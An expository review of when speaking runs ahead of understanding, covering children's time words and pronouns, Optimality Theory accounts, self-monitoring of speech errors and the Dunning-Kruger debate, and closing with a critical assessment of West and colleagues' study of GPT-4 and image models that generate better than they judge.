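Children say "today", "tomorrow" and "yesterday" before they understand them. They start to say "today" at around 24 months, "tomorrow" at around 30 months and "yesterday" at around 36 months, according to studies reviewed in *The Development of Temporal Concepts* (Zhang and Hudson, 2018). One researcher gave children between two and four a different toy on each of three days in a row, and on the middle day asked for a toy "from yesterday" and one "for tomorrow". The two-year-olds barely understood either word, the three-year-olds did better with "yesterday", and the four-year-olds understood both. In another study, children could tell past from future at two and a half when only the verb showed it ("threw" or "will throw"), but not until five and a half when the sentence also had an expression such as "tomorrow" or "in a while".

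Time words are weaker evidence than pronouns that production can run ahead of understanding, because children often use them wrongly. In one case study, a 30-month-old put "today", "next Monday" and "last night" in the right places in sentences, but "now" was the only time word the child used for the right time. Production, as defined earlier, means finding words that express a meaning, which takes more than putting them in the right place.

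Zhang and Hudson suggest that children can learn to say "yesterday" and "tomorrow" by noticing that the words differ and where they go in a sentence. To understand the words, a child must also place events in order relative to a present that keeps moving. Four-year-olds find this hard even without such words. In one study, most four-year-olds asked in the weeks after Halloween agreed that Halloween was coming soon.

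### One grammar for "cat" and "ta"

These cases are a problem for linguists, who usually assume that a person speaks and listens with the same grammar. A grammar good enough for speaking seems like it should be good enough for listening too. The more familiar order, in which children understand more than they can say, raises the reverse problem, and Smolensky (1996) proposed a solution to it in *On the Comprehension/Production Dilemma in Child Language*.

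Smolensky gives reasons to doubt that a child who says "ta" for "cat" does so because the child cannot yet pronounce "cat". Children can often imitate sounds that they avoid in their own speech. Some also shift their sounds along in a chain. One child said "puddle" for "puzzle" but "puggle" for "puddle", even though the child could pronounce "puddle".

Smolensky's solution uses Optimality Theory, which he developed with Alan Prince. The theory treats a grammar as a list of constraints, ranked from strongest to weakest. Every possible pairing of a stored word with a pronunciation breaks some of them. The grammar selects the pairing that does best on the strongest constraint where the candidates differ, however badly it does on weaker ones. Smolensky assumes that a young child's grammar ranks constraints favouring simple sounds above those favouring the exact pronunciation the child has stored.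 The constraints favouring simple sounds include bans on consonants at the end of a syllable and on sounds such as "k".

| Word in the child's memory | Pronunciation | Keep sounds simple (stronger) | Match the stored word (weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | "ta" | kept | broken |
| "cat" | "cat" | broken | kept |
| "skatty" (an invented word) | "cat" | broken | broken |

When the child tries to say "cat", the stored word is fixed and the pronunciations "ta" and "cat" compete. The child says "ta" because only "cat" breaks the stronger constraint.

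When a child hears an adult say "cat", the pronunciation is fixed, and the child has to work out whether the stored word it matches is "cat" or "skatty". Both options have the same pronunciation, so they break the simplicity constraint equally. The choice then depends on the weaker constraint, and the child correctly understands "cat".

The result depends on a constraint no longer mattering when all the remaining candidates break it equally. Which constraints drop out depends on whether the person is speaking or listening. Smolensky applies the same reasoning to sentences. Some English-speaking children say "Who do you think who the cat chased?", with an extra "who", but the same grammar lets them analyse the adult version, "Who do you think the cat chased?"

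The gap between understanding and speaking also helps children learn. Whenever a child's constraints favor the form the child would say over the form the child heard, the child can lower the ranking of the constraints responsible. For example, a child who hears "cat" correctly but says "ta" can learn that the constraints favoring simple forms rank too high.

Smolensky's proposal has met several objections, including a direct response from Reiss and Hale in *The Comprehension/Production Dilemma in Child Language*. Boersma (1999), in *Phonology-semantics interaction in OT, and its acquisition*, argues that a single grammar fails when a word's sound changes with its surroundings. The Dutch words "rad" (wheel) and "rat" (rat) sound identical on their own, because Dutch speakers pronounce a final "d" as "t". A listener who always picked the stored word closest to the sound would hear "rat" and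 never understand anyone talking about a wheel. Boersma concludes that a grammar for understanding also needs constraints that depend on context and on how common each word is. Smolensky had anticipated such cases, and suggested that the grammar would handle them correctly if it evaluated all the forms of a word together, such as its singular and plural.

Such proposals also had little direct evidence at first. Gierut notes in *Experimental Validation of OT Solutions to the Comprehension–Production Dilemma* that they had appeared without data on perception and production from the same child, and provides such data.

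### The same method with the order reversed

Cannizzaro and Hendriks explain the Dutch results in the same way. They assume one constraint that the subject comes before the object and another that the subject is animate and the object is not. Word order is the stronger constraint in adult Dutch, but animacy may be stronger in a young child's grammar.

A child with this ranking who hears "The car is pushing the cow" has two possible readings, one with the car pushing and one with the cow pushing. Word order favours the car, but animacy is stronger and favours the cow, so the child wrongly concludes that the cow is pushing. When the same child wants to say that a car is pushing a cow, the meaning is already fixed. Every candidate sentence has an inanimate pusher, so all of them break the animacy constraint equally. Only word order distinguishes them, so the child says the sentence correctly.

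Evidence from beyond the children's behavior also supports the animacy constraint. In Awtuw, a language of Papua New Guinea, listeners take the more animate noun as the subject unless it carries an ending that marks it as the object. Even Dutch adults were about 0.3 seconds slower to choose the right picture when the subject was a vehicle.

But the scores do not fit the ranking very well. When both nouns are animals, animacy favours neither, so the children should follow word order and be right. On these sentences, the two-year-olds were right only 40% of the time and the three-year-olds 73%. When a vehicle acts on an animal, a child with the immature ranking should nearly always be wrong, yet both groups were right about half the time. The explanation therefore gets the direction of the errors right but does not account for many of them, which may come from something else, such as inattention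 or an unsteady grasp of word order.

Mognon and colleagues use two constraints for "some" and "all". The stronger one is that "all" refers only to complete sets, and the weaker one is that speakers should use the strongest word available. If five out of five roses are red, a child describing them says "all", because "some" would break the weaker constraint. If only three are red, the child says "some", because "all" would break the stronger one. But a child who hears "some" could take it to mean three roses or five, because the speaker has already chosen the word and the constraint on "all" does not apply.

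On this account, a three-year-old who correctly says "some of the roses" is choosing the strongest word that is true. This doesn't require thinking about what a listener will infer, so the child has not produced an implicature. This makes it less mysterious, and less impressive, that children's production is ahead of their comprehension, because they can speak correctly without the reasoning that listening requires.

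### Considering what the speaker could have said

*Pronouns in competition*, by Petra Hendriks and colleagues, sets out her and Jennifer Spenader's account of pronouns using the sentence "Bert washed him". The account needs three constraints, ranked by strength.

| Word and meaning | A reflexive must refer to the subject | Avoid pronouns | Avoid reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "himself", meaning Bert | kept | kept | broken |
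| "himself", meaning someone else | broken | kept | broken |
| "him", meaning Bert | kept | broken | kept |
| "him", meaning someone else | kept | broken | kept |

A child who wants to say that Bert washed Bert chooses between "himself" and "him". The child correctly says "himself", because avoiding pronouns is more important than avoiding reflexives. If Bert washed someone else, the child correctly says "him", because "himself" would break the strongest constraint.

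A child who hears "himself" will also get it right, because only one of its meanings satisfies the strongest constraint. But the two meanings of "him" break the same constraint, so the child has no grammatical reason to choose one and guesses. This would explain why five-year-olds said yes to the Mama Bear question about half the time.

Adults have the same constraints in the same order but consider both directions at once. An adult who hears "him" can reason that a speaker who meant Bert would have said "himself", so the speaker must mean someone else. Formally, a pairing of word and meaning survives only if no better surviving pairing has the same word or the same meaning. "Himself" meaning Bert is the best pairing in the table. It eliminates "himself" meaning someone else, which has the same word, and "him" meaning Bert, which has the same meaning. The only meaning left for "him" is someone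 else.

This process explains why children use both "himself" and "him" correctly and understand "himself", but guess at "him". Mognon and her co-authors use the same process to explain how adults understand "some". They make the testable prediction that children who are better at thinking about what other people know and intend will be better at understanding "some", but no better at saying it.

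The account has weak points. None of the three constraints distinguishes "Mama Bear" from "every bear", so it predicts guessing in both cases, but Chien and Wexler's five-year-olds did not guess about "every bear". It also requires the constraint against pronouns to outrank the constraint against reflexives. Silke Fischer's analysis of adult languages, which the 2007 paper tries to combine with this account, ranks them in the opposite order. Considering the speaker's options may also be unnecessary. *On the Asymmetrical Difficulty of Acquiring Person Reference in French* explains the French pattern by children's immature ranking of constraints, and concludes that adult interpretation is compatible with two-way reasoning but does not require it.

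If Conroy and colleagues are right that four-year-olds mostly succeed when the story is clear, there is also less difficulty to explain. Two-way reasoning could still explain why pronouns are harder than reflexives, but four-year-olds would have to be able to do it much of the time.

### How adults adjust to the person they are talking to

Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, apply the idea of a single system to conversation between people who already know a language. They call comprehension and production "one model run in two directions". A listener has an utterance *u* and looks for the message *m* that makes this sum largest:

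log P(u | m) + log P(m)

The first term measures how likely the other person would be to say *u* if they meant *m*. The second measures how likely they would be to mean *m* in the first place. A speaker has a message and looks for the utterance that makes the corresponding sum largest:

log P(m | u) + log P(u)

The first term is how likely the partner is to recover the message from the utterance, and the second is higher for utterances that are easy to say and suit the partner. The calculation uses the same beliefs about the partner in both directions, including a belief about their *fidelity*, or how reliably they match words to meanings.

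Wu and Cai built the model to explain why people who think their partner has a weak command of the language pay less attention to that person's exact words when listening, but choose their own more carefully when speaking. Listeners who heard "The mother gave the candle the daughter" in a strong foreign accent were more likely to assume that the daughter got the candle. Parents telling a story to a younger child named the characters more often and used fewer pronouns.

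A belief about how reliable a partner is can affect both how people interpret the partner's words and how much they say to the partner. In an illustration by Wu and Cai, a high-fidelity speaker's words favour the literal reading over the sensible one by about 70 to 1, and a low-fidelity speaker's words favour it by only about 4 to 1. If the sensible reading was ten times more likely before anyone spoke (this figure is invented), the literal reading becomes 7 times more likely for the reliable speaker, while the sensible one remains 2.5 times more likely for the unreliable speaker. When the partner is the listener, a reliable one needs only one clue, such as "the cup". For an unreliable one, each clue favours the intended meaning by 4 to 1, so two clues, such as "the red cup", favour it by 16 to 1. If fidelity is extremely low, each extra clue adds almost nothing and is not worth the effort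 of saying, so the model predicts that speakers will eventually stop trying.

The model describes adults who adjust to other people, so it does not explain why a three-year-old says "her" correctly but misunderstands it. It does show that running one system in both directions can have very different effects on listening and speaking. It also assumes that the partner has the same fidelity in speaking and understanding, which matters for the question of order. Someone who makes this assumption will expect a fluent speaker to be a good listener. Wu and Cai note that this assumption may fail for artificial partners, since people may expect even a machine that speaks fluently to mishear them.

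### Autism and hyperlexia

Some autistic children appear to speak better than they understand. On standard language tests, they score closer to what is typical for their age in speaking than in understanding. Some researchers have described this pattern as characteristic of autism, partly because autistic children often repeat whole phrases they have heard, which can make their speech sound more advanced than it is.

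The evidence that autistic children as a group speak better than they understand is weak. A 2015 meta-analysis of more than 70 studies by Elaine Kwok and colleagues found that speaking and understanding were about equally delayed on average. Some individual children do have this profile, but a test score compares a child with other children of the same age. A child can be two years behind in understanding and one year behind in speaking and still understand more words than he says. These scores, much like the results for Williams syndrome, are therefore evidence of an unusual balance between the two skills, but not evidence that a child's speech exceeds his understanding in absolute terms.

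Children with *hyperlexia* learn to read words aloud unusually early, often before they are five and without teaching, but understand much less of what they read. A 2017 review by Alexia Ostrolenk and colleagues found that 84% of the reported cases were autistic. The profile is real, but much of the research describes single children or small groups chosen because they read aloud better than they understand, so these studies can't show how common the gap is.

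Hyperlexia is also a poor example of production in the sense used here, because a child can read aloud by turning letters into sounds, without having anything to say. Many adults who understand almost no Italian could read a page of it aloud well enough for an Italian speaker to follow.

### Recalling words without recognising them

Most people find it easier to recognise a word from a list than to recall it. In 1973, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed that recall can sometimes be easier. Participants studied pairs of loosely related words, such as "glue" and "chair", knowing that they would have to remember the second one. The experimenters then gave them a word closely related to the second one, such as "table", and asked them to write down whatever it brought to mind, and many wrote "chair".

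The participants then marked any words they had just written that had also been on the list. They recognised only about a quarter of the list words they had written. Finally, the experimenters gave them back the original cues, such as "glue" for "chair", and they recalled nearly two-thirds of the list, including words like "chair" that they had written down but failed to recognise.

Tulving and Thomson explained the result by proposing that people store a word together with the context in which they met it. The word "glue" restored that context and "table" did not, so recall had a better cue than recognition. The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that recognising an answer is always easier than retrieving it, but it does not show anyone producing a word without understanding it, because the participants knew what "chair" meant throughout. Davidson and colleagues compare a model's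 verification to recognition and its generation to recall. In people, either recognition or recall can be easier, depending on which test supplies better cues.

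## When do people become able to judge whether language is right?

Children correct their own slips almost as soon as they can talk, but they take longer to learn to judge whether other people's sentences are right. A few can reject scrambled word order at two or three, and some can say that a sentence is grammatical but silly between the ages of five and eight. According to the best evidence, children learn to judge word order after they can use it and understand it. Adults mostly get better at judging work as they get better at doing it, though in some skills people learn to judge what they cannot do.

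### Judging other people's sentences

In 1972 the psychologists Lila Gleitman, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Shipley published a test of three girls aged about two and a half. Each girl watched her mother read out short commands, some normal ("Bring me the ball") and some scrambled ("Ball me the bring"), while an experimenter called each one "good" or "silly". Then the girl took over the judging. The girls called scrambled commands silly more often than normal ones, but they also called many scrambled ones good. When they tried to fix a silly command, they usually changed what it asked for and seldom put its words back in order.

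A child may also call a command silly for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as not wanting to fetch the ball. De Villiers and de Villiers (1972), in *Early judgments of semantic and syntactic acceptability by children*, separated judgments of word order from judgments of meaning. In a game with hand puppets, two- and three-year-olds heard normal commands, commands with reversed word order and commands that made no sense (invented examples: "Eat the cake", "Cake the eat" and "Eat the sky"). The children had to correct any command they called wrong. Only those with the most advanced language could judge and correct a significant number of the reversed commands. The less advanced children could reject nonsense but not bad word order.

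Children who judged well also tended to speak in longer sentences and to understand sentences in which only the word order shows who did what to whom. So a child who can reject "Cake the eat" has usually made some progress in both speaking and understanding. The Dutch two-year-olds described earlier usually put subject and object in the right order when they spoke, but children of that age mostly cannot reject the wrong order when they hear it.

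This sequence is fairly convincing for word order, but part of the delay probably comes from the task. To judge a sentence, a child has to follow the rules of the game and ignore what the sentence asks for, and using word order in conversation requires neither. De Villiers and De Villiers (1974), in *Competence and performance in child language*, compared production, comprehension, judgment and correction of a single word-order rule, and used the comparison to question whether researchers can talk about a child's "competence" at all. If the four tests give different answers, it is unclear which one shows whether the child knows the rule.

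Older children can judge more than word order. Gleitman, Gleitman and Shipley also questioned children aged five to eight, and some could say that a sentence sounded fine even though it described something impossible. In *Child judgments of sentences varying in grammatical complexity*, Scholl and Ryan gave 24 five-year-olds and 24 seven-year-olds negative sentences and questions at three levels of grammatical complexity. The children's judgments varied with the level.

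These judgments keep improving for years. In 2008 Ben Ambridge and colleagues had children aged 5–6 and 9–10, and adults, rate sentences on a five-point scale. Some sentences used a verb in a way English does not allow, as in "The clown laughed the man". All the groups preferred the correct sentences, most strongly for common verbs and least strongly for invented verbs. The 9- and 10-year-olds preferred them more strongly than the 5- and 6-year-olds did. Five-year-olds have been talking in sentences for about three years, so the judgment of such errors is still developing long after children speak fluently.

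### Do children accept the mistakes they make themselves?

Some evidence suggests that children judge sentences with the same grammar they speak with, so that a child who says "goed" would think "goed" is fine. In *Error assimilation as a mechanism in language learning*, Platt and MacWhinney recorded the ungrammatical sentences of four 4-year-olds, then had each child judge new sentences. Some contained errors like the child's own, some contained "baby errors", and some were correct. The children corrected their own kind of error significantly less often than the baby errors. In 1999, Mabel Rice, Kenneth Wexler and Sean Redmond similarly found that children with a language impairment accepted sentences with missing tense endings, which they often produced, but rejected other errors that they rarely made.

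But Kazuko Hiramatsu and Diane Lillo-Martin reported in 1998 that some children rejected negative questions with an extra auxiliary verb, such as "What did he didn't eat?", even though they said such questions themselves. These children's judgment was ahead of their speech, much like that of the boy who said "fis" but would not accept it from an adult.

One explanation is that the errors have different causes. A child who says "goed" because he has not yet learned "went" has no better form to compare it with, so "goed" sounds right. A child who knows how to form a negative question may still put in the extra "did" because planning the sentence is hard, yet notice the mistake when someone else makes it, since listening doesn't require that planning. On this view, judgment lags behind speech when the child hasn't learned the correct form, and is ahead of it when the child knows the form but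 can't yet produce it reliably. The three studies fit this explanation but did not test it, and they examined different errors in different children.

### Catching one's own slips

Children judge their own speech much earlier than other people's. *Did I say dog or cat?*, by Hanley, Cortis and colleagues, reviews diary studies in which children correct their own words almost as soon as they can speak. Two- and three-year-olds can often respond sensibly when an adult asks what they meant, and sometimes correct the error. Between the ages of one and five, children correct a growing share of their mistakes. Annette Karmiloff-Smith found in 1986 that children aged 4 to 12 were far better at catching and correcting their errors than at explaining what was wrong.

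Most of this evidence comes from ordinary conversation, where it is hard to know what a child meant to say. If a child says "I saw a doggy", an adult who wasn't there can't tell whether the animal was a cat. Hanley and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding what the children had to describe. They showed nine familiar cartoon animals to children aged about 5 to 7, moved some above or below others, and asked the children to say what happened. The children had to name six animals on each of 30 trials. Repeating a few similar words causes mix-ups, and 62 children said the wrong animal or direction 792 times. They had been told to correct any mistake they noticed, and they corrected 344 (43%).

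Older children corrected a larger share of their errors, but age explained only 17% of the differences between children. The average child corrected 52% of their errors, while only 43% of all the children's errors combined were corrected, so children who made more errors tended to correct a smaller share of them. These children seem to have been weak at both producing the right word and noticing a wrong one.

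There are two main explanations of how speakers notice their own mistakes. In the 1980s the psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that they use comprehension. They listen to what they say, or to the silent version just before they say it, understand it as they would another person's speech, and compare the result with what they meant. This account needs no separate checking system, because, in Levelt's words, "controlling one's own speech is like attending to somebody else's talk". On this account, children also benefit from understanding words before they can say them well, since a child who understands "cat" and "dog" better than he can say them can use that understanding to correct his speech.

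Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, propose that speakers can detect errors through production rather than comprehension. When a speaker sees a cat and looks for its name, related words such as "dog" also become active, though usually much less than "cat". When two words are almost equally active, the speaker is likely to choose the wrong one, so this closeness, which they call *conflict*, works as a warning. The speaker does not have to understand the word that came out or know what the right one would have been. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, compares this to a smoke detector, which can signal a fire without knowing what a fire is.

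The warning is useful only if conflict is unusual. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a practised speaker's best word leads the runner-up by 0.6 when the speaker gets the word right and by 0.1 when the speaker slips. An alarm that goes off whenever the lead is below 0.3 will catch the slips and ignore the correct words. If a young child's leads are 0.15 and 0.1, the same alarm goes off every time, and no other threshold separates the two cases well, because the leads vary from one attempt to the next. So the account predicts that children will get better at catching errors as they get better at producing words, and that the improvement will be specific to the kind of error. Noticing "dog" for "cat" should depend on how strongly meanings are linked to words, while noticing "dat" for "cat" should depend on how strongly words are linked to sounds.

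Hanley and colleagues, who include Nozari, tested this by estimating the strength of both links for each child from the errors the child made in a separate picture-naming test. As predicted, children with stronger links from meaning to words corrected more of their animal mix-ups (a correlation of 0.34), while the strength of the links from words to sounds made no difference (0.06). But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the differences between children. The analysis also did not account for how well the children understood words. Children who name pictures well probably understand words well too, so the correlation could be much the same if children caught their errors by using their understanding of words.

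### Evidence from speakers with brain damage

Speakers can check their words before saying them. Some interrupt themselves 100 to 150 milliseconds after an error begins, which is too soon for them to have heard it. They also catch errors when loud noise stops them hearing themselves. Both accounts allow for an inner check but differ on how it works. Nozari and her co-authors accept that people also use comprehension to monitor what they have said aloud.

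People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, give a better test, because the damage can impair understanding and speaking to different degrees. If people rely on comprehension to check their own speech, patients who understand less should catch fewer of their own errors. Nozari and her co-authors found no such relationship in 29 patients. Instead, the strength of the part of speech production where an error arose predicted a patient's success in catching it.

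Later and larger studies do show a relationship. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, a defence of the comprehension account, cites a study of 48 stroke patients in which those who understood speech better also caught more of their own errors. Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, found that the relationship depends on the kind of error. Stroke patients named pictures, and the researchers counted an error as caught if the patient rejected the word or tried to correct it. Among 32 patients who made enough errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", only their score on matching spoken words to pictures predicted how many they caught. Among 58 patients who made enough errors of sound, the best predictors were how fluently they spoke and their scores on memory tests that require mental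 control.

This is probably the best evidence that comprehension contributes to noticing a wrong word, but it comes from only 32 people. Their average score on the matching test was 92%, so most of them differed little in comprehension. The study also measured naming by overall accuracy, which is cruder than the separate link strengths that Nozari's account depends on.

Roelofs also argues that the lack of correlation in the 29 patients would not refute the comprehension account. A speaker has to compare the word understood with the word intended, and damage might impair only that comparison. Damage might also impair the hearing of speech but leave the inner route intact. One woman with severe auditory agnosia, an inability to make sense of sounds, still caught nearly all her sound errors, although she ignored her errors of meaning. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the account harder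 to test, because few patterns in patients could count against the account if, as Roelofs concludes, good comprehension is neither necessary nor sufficient for good self-monitoring.

Nozari emphasizes cases where patients say "no" to their own word without offering another. In one study, they did this for 38% of errors of meaning and only 8% of errors of sound. She takes this as evidence that speakers can detect an error without a correct word to compare it with. But a comprehension check could also work without the correct word. A patient who looks at a picture of a cat and hears himself say "dog" can compare the two meanings and know that the animal isn't a dog, even if he can't find the word "cat".

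The opposite failure, in which a speaker says the right word without noticing, is harder to explain by comprehension. Nozari describes a patient who made a long string of attempts at "igloo", such as "ajglu", then said it correctly and kept correcting himself. If he had understood his own speech normally and compared it with what he meant, he should have stopped.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a comprehension account. Nozari argues that Roelofs's version no longer qualifies because it drops Levelt's idea that the check is conscious. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, replies that using the comprehension system is what defines such an account. The evidence is most consistent with speakers having more than one check. They may therefore be able to judge their own words to some extent without relying on understanding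 them, although the evidence for this is strongest for errors of sound.

### Do experts understand before they can do?

West and colleagues cite three works on expertise for their claim that people nearly always need basic understanding before they can produce expert-level work.

*Understanding Expertise* (2017) is a textbook by Fernand Gobet, a psychologist known for his research on chess. Chess is a good example of the claim. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, strong players can reconstruct far more of it than weak players, but the advantage largely disappears when the pieces are placed at random. So strong players see more in a position as well as choosing better moves. Patricia Alexander's *The Development of Expertise* (2003) describes learners moving from scattered knowledge of a field to a connected grasp of its principles, and finally to proficiency, when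 they add new knowledge to the field. This is the closest of the three to what West and colleagues say, because original work comes last. David Berliner's 1994 chapter on expertise draws heavily on teachers and reviews how experts read a situation more quickly and accurately than beginners.

All three support the idea that understanding and skill go together in experts. But they are a textbook, a theoretical article and a review, and none is an experiment that tested which came first. Comparing strong players with weak ones can't show this either, since the strong players may have learned to see more by playing thousands of games. Berliner's wider work on teachers also describes experts as acting largely by intuition, often without being able to say why. That is a problem for the idea if "understanding" means being able to answer questions about one's own work.

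The weak form of the claim is still plausible. It would be surprising to meet a lawyer who drafted excellent contracts and couldn't say what a contract was for. But this judgment comes from everyday experience, and the three works do not measure how often it fails.

### Judging and doing

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that in many fields, doing something well takes the same skills as judging whether it has been done well. In one of their experiments, students at Cornell University took a 20-question grammar test in which they decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or should be replaced by one of several alternatives. The quarter with the lowest scores were on average at about the 10th percentile, but they guessed that they had done better than about 61% of the students.

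Some weeks later, students from the top and bottom quarters marked five tests that others had taken. The bottom quarter marked less accurately and did not lower their opinion of their own results. The top quarter, who had underestimated themselves, raised their estimates after seeing how others had answered.

Critics, starting with Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, pointed out that the first result can appear even if weak students judge themselves as well as strong ones do. Suppose every student guesses the 61st percentile, whatever their score. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, overestimate themselves by 48.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average rank is 87.5, underestimate themselves by 26.5. This is close to the pattern Kruger and Dunning reported, though no student in the example has any insight into their own rank. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski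 used methods that avoid this problem on the intelligence scores of 929 people and found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately.

The effect may be more than an artifact. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths tested several thousand people on grammar and logic in 2021, and compared two models of how people estimate their own scores. The better-fitting model assumed that low scorers were worse at telling which of their answers were right.

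The marking result avoids the statistical problem because it does not depend on self-estimates. But students taking the grammar test judged sentences rather than writing them, so taking the test and marking it were nearly the same task. A student who believes that a wrong option is right will choose it on her own paper and approve it on someone else's. The result therefore shows that people who are bad at judging grammar do badly at both tasks, but it is little evidence of whether they could write a grammatical sentence.

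Kruger and Dunning recognised that when a skill depends on more than knowledge, people can judge it well without being able to perform it. Their example was basketball coaches, who may understand the game very well without being able to play it at a high level. But even in basketball, playing seems to help with judging. In a 2008 experiment, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues showed people films of free throws, stopped the films early, and asked whether the ball would go in. Elite players were more accurate than coaches and sports journalists, who had watched plenty of basketball. The players could also tell earlier, from the movements of the shooter's body before the ball left the hand.

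## What evidence says that language models generate better than they understand?

Adults who can write a good answer can mostly recognize one too, but this may not hold for language models. In the best-known study, West and colleagues (2023) found that on most tasks GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both wrote acceptable answers more often than people did but were worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. Other researchers then found models rejecting their own correct answers, accepting wrong ones and misapplying concepts they had just defined. The evidence is fairly good for models from 2023 to 2025, though some of it depends on how researchers scored the tests and on guesses about how people would have done. Nobody seems to have repeated the original study on the models of 2026, and newer work on related tasks often finds the opposite pattern.

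### What the hypothesis compares

West and colleagues use g for how well someone does a task by generating an answer, and u for how well they understand the same task. Their hypothesis for a task t is

if g(person, t) = g(model, t), then u(person, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a margin that they describe only as "reasonably large". In words, if a person and a model write equally good answers, the person should understand clearly more.

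The formula compares a model's understanding with that of people who generate equally well, not with the model's own generation. For example, a model might write an acceptable summary 80% of the time and pick the right summary from a list 85% of the time. If people who write equally good summaries pick the right one 97% of the time, the model fits the hypothesis, even though it scores higher on understanding than on generation. The popular claim that models generate better than they understand is stronger, and the study supports it less well.

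### Picking the right answer

West and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 datasets covering conversation, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and inference, with 500 examples from each. In one version, the model wrote an answer and crowd workers said whether it was acceptable. In the other, which they call *selective evaluation*, the model had to choose the right answer from a list. For the human scores, workers took the same multiple-choice tests and judged the datasets' human-written reference answers.

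A dataset supported the hypothesis if the model did better than people at writing and worse at choosing. At least one of the two models did this on 10 of the 13 datasets and both did on 7, for a total of 17 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset. If models and people were equally good at both tasks, chance would produce this pattern in about a quarter of the combinations, or six or seven. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall result. It could explain some individual cases, because West and colleagues counted the direction of each difference without requiring it to exceed ε, and a score near 80% on 500 examples can easily be off by three or four points.

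The human scores have two weaknesses. Different people wrote the reference answers and took the multiple-choice tests, so the study did not measure whether someone who writes good answers also chooses well. The human score for choosing was based on the majority vote of three workers, from a pool of 130 who had passed a paid qualifying round, while the model answered alone. If each worker is right 85% of the time on two-option questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Some of the human lead may therefore come from majority voting.

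### Hard foils and the 19% score

Two of the datasets came without wrong options, or foils, so West and colleagues made them. One was XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries. The easy foils were correct summaries of other articles. For the hard foils, they replaced up to two names or similar details in the article with others of the same kind from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered text. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time against easy foils and 19% of the time against hard ones. People did well against both. The other dataset, FaithDial, showed a much smaller difference.

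Random guessing would score about 50% with two options and 25% with four, so a score of 19% suggests that GPT-4 preferred the foils, which it had written itself, to the correct summaries, which people had written. In a separate comparison, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to those written by people because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant and more informative. GPT-4 may have chosen the foils for the same reasons. That would still be bad judgment, since the task was to find the accurate summary, but the test can't distinguish it from a failure to understand the article.

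This score also affects the claim that understanding and generation are less closely related in models than in people. The claim is based on a chart with one point for each dataset, where the two scores rise together more steeply for people than for GPT-4. The chart uses the scores against hard foils for XSUM and FaithDial, so one of its 13 points is the 19%, and a single extreme point can change the slope of a line considerably.

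### Questions about a model's own text

West and colleagues' other test, *interrogative evaluation*, asked models about text they had written. In one task, a model got a one-sentence summary, wrote an article to match it, and then chose the best summary of that article from several options. In another, it wrote the start of a conversation and then chose the line that should come next. The researchers kept only texts that people had checked and found correct. The models still made frequent mistakes, and crowd workers did better on the same questions.

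This shows that people read GPT-4's writing more accurately than GPT-4 did. Testing the hypothesis also requires a score for people answering questions about their own writing. Collecting that score would have been complicated, so West and colleagues assumed it would be nearly perfect. The assumption is plausible for a two-paragraph story. But a writer remembers what she meant, including things she left out, while a model that receives its text back in a prompt has only the text. The test is therefore closer to reading comprehension than to questioning an author about her own work.

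GPT-4's story about the three house-builders comes from a small extra set of examples that West and colleagues built by looking for simple questions GPT-4 got wrong, so the set can't show how common such mistakes are. Some of the mistakes are also debatable. GPT-4 said the story "suggests that the plumbing was added after the walls and roof". West and colleagues marked this wrong because builders usually put pipes in before closing up the walls, but the story does mention the walls and roof first.

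The pattern reversed in one part of the study, where GPT-4 had to write text under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last. It was often better at judging whether its text met the constraint than at meeting it. West and colleagues suggest that precise constraints are easy to check but hard to meet.

### Images

For images, West and colleagues tested generation and understanding with different programs. Midjourney drew pictures from written descriptions. CLIP and OpenCLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a text but cannot draw, chose which of two pictures better matched a description. The table gives the results for four sets of descriptions, with the best score from any version of CLIP or OpenCLIP on each.

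| | COCO | PaintSkill | T2ICompBench | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney drew a matching picture | 85% | 80% | 71% | 63% |
| Best model chose the matching picture | 88% | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| People chose the matching picture | 93% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Generation scored lower than discrimination on all four sets, contrary to the popular version of the claim. Part of the difference is luck, since the models had only two pictures to choose from. Corrected for guessing, their discrimination scores fall to about 75%, 71%, 76% and 69%, which puts Midjourney's drawing ahead on the first two sets and behind on the last two. Midjourney also had an advantage because it drew four pictures for each description and West and colleagues scored the description as a whole.

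West and colleagues assumed, without asking anyone to draw, that an average person could not match Midjourney's style. They concluded that the image models exceed people at generation and lag behind them at understanding. But their drawing score measured only whether the picture matched the description, not its style. Many of the PaintSkill descriptions specify only the number of objects or their positions, and a patient person with crayons might well draw more than 80% of those correctly. Even if people would do worse, Midjourney and CLIP are separate systems, so comparing them can't show that one system draws things it doesn't understand.

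They also asked other models questions about Midjourney's pictures. People answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly and the best models 85% to 93%, depending on the set. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered 56% to 74% correctly, and several older and simpler models did better than Bard.

### Why might generation run ahead?

West and colleagues propose several causes but tested none of them. One is the training objective, which rewards understanding only indirectly. A model also learns from many authors at once, so it may produce text that is typical of its kind but neglects details that a particular author would get right. It is trained on far more text than any person could read (they estimate that reading all of Wikipedia would take someone over 32 years), so it may reuse a solution from its training data where a person would have to reason. Finally, developers may favour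 designs that are good at generation, because generation is harder for people and therefore more valuable.

### Grading trivia answers

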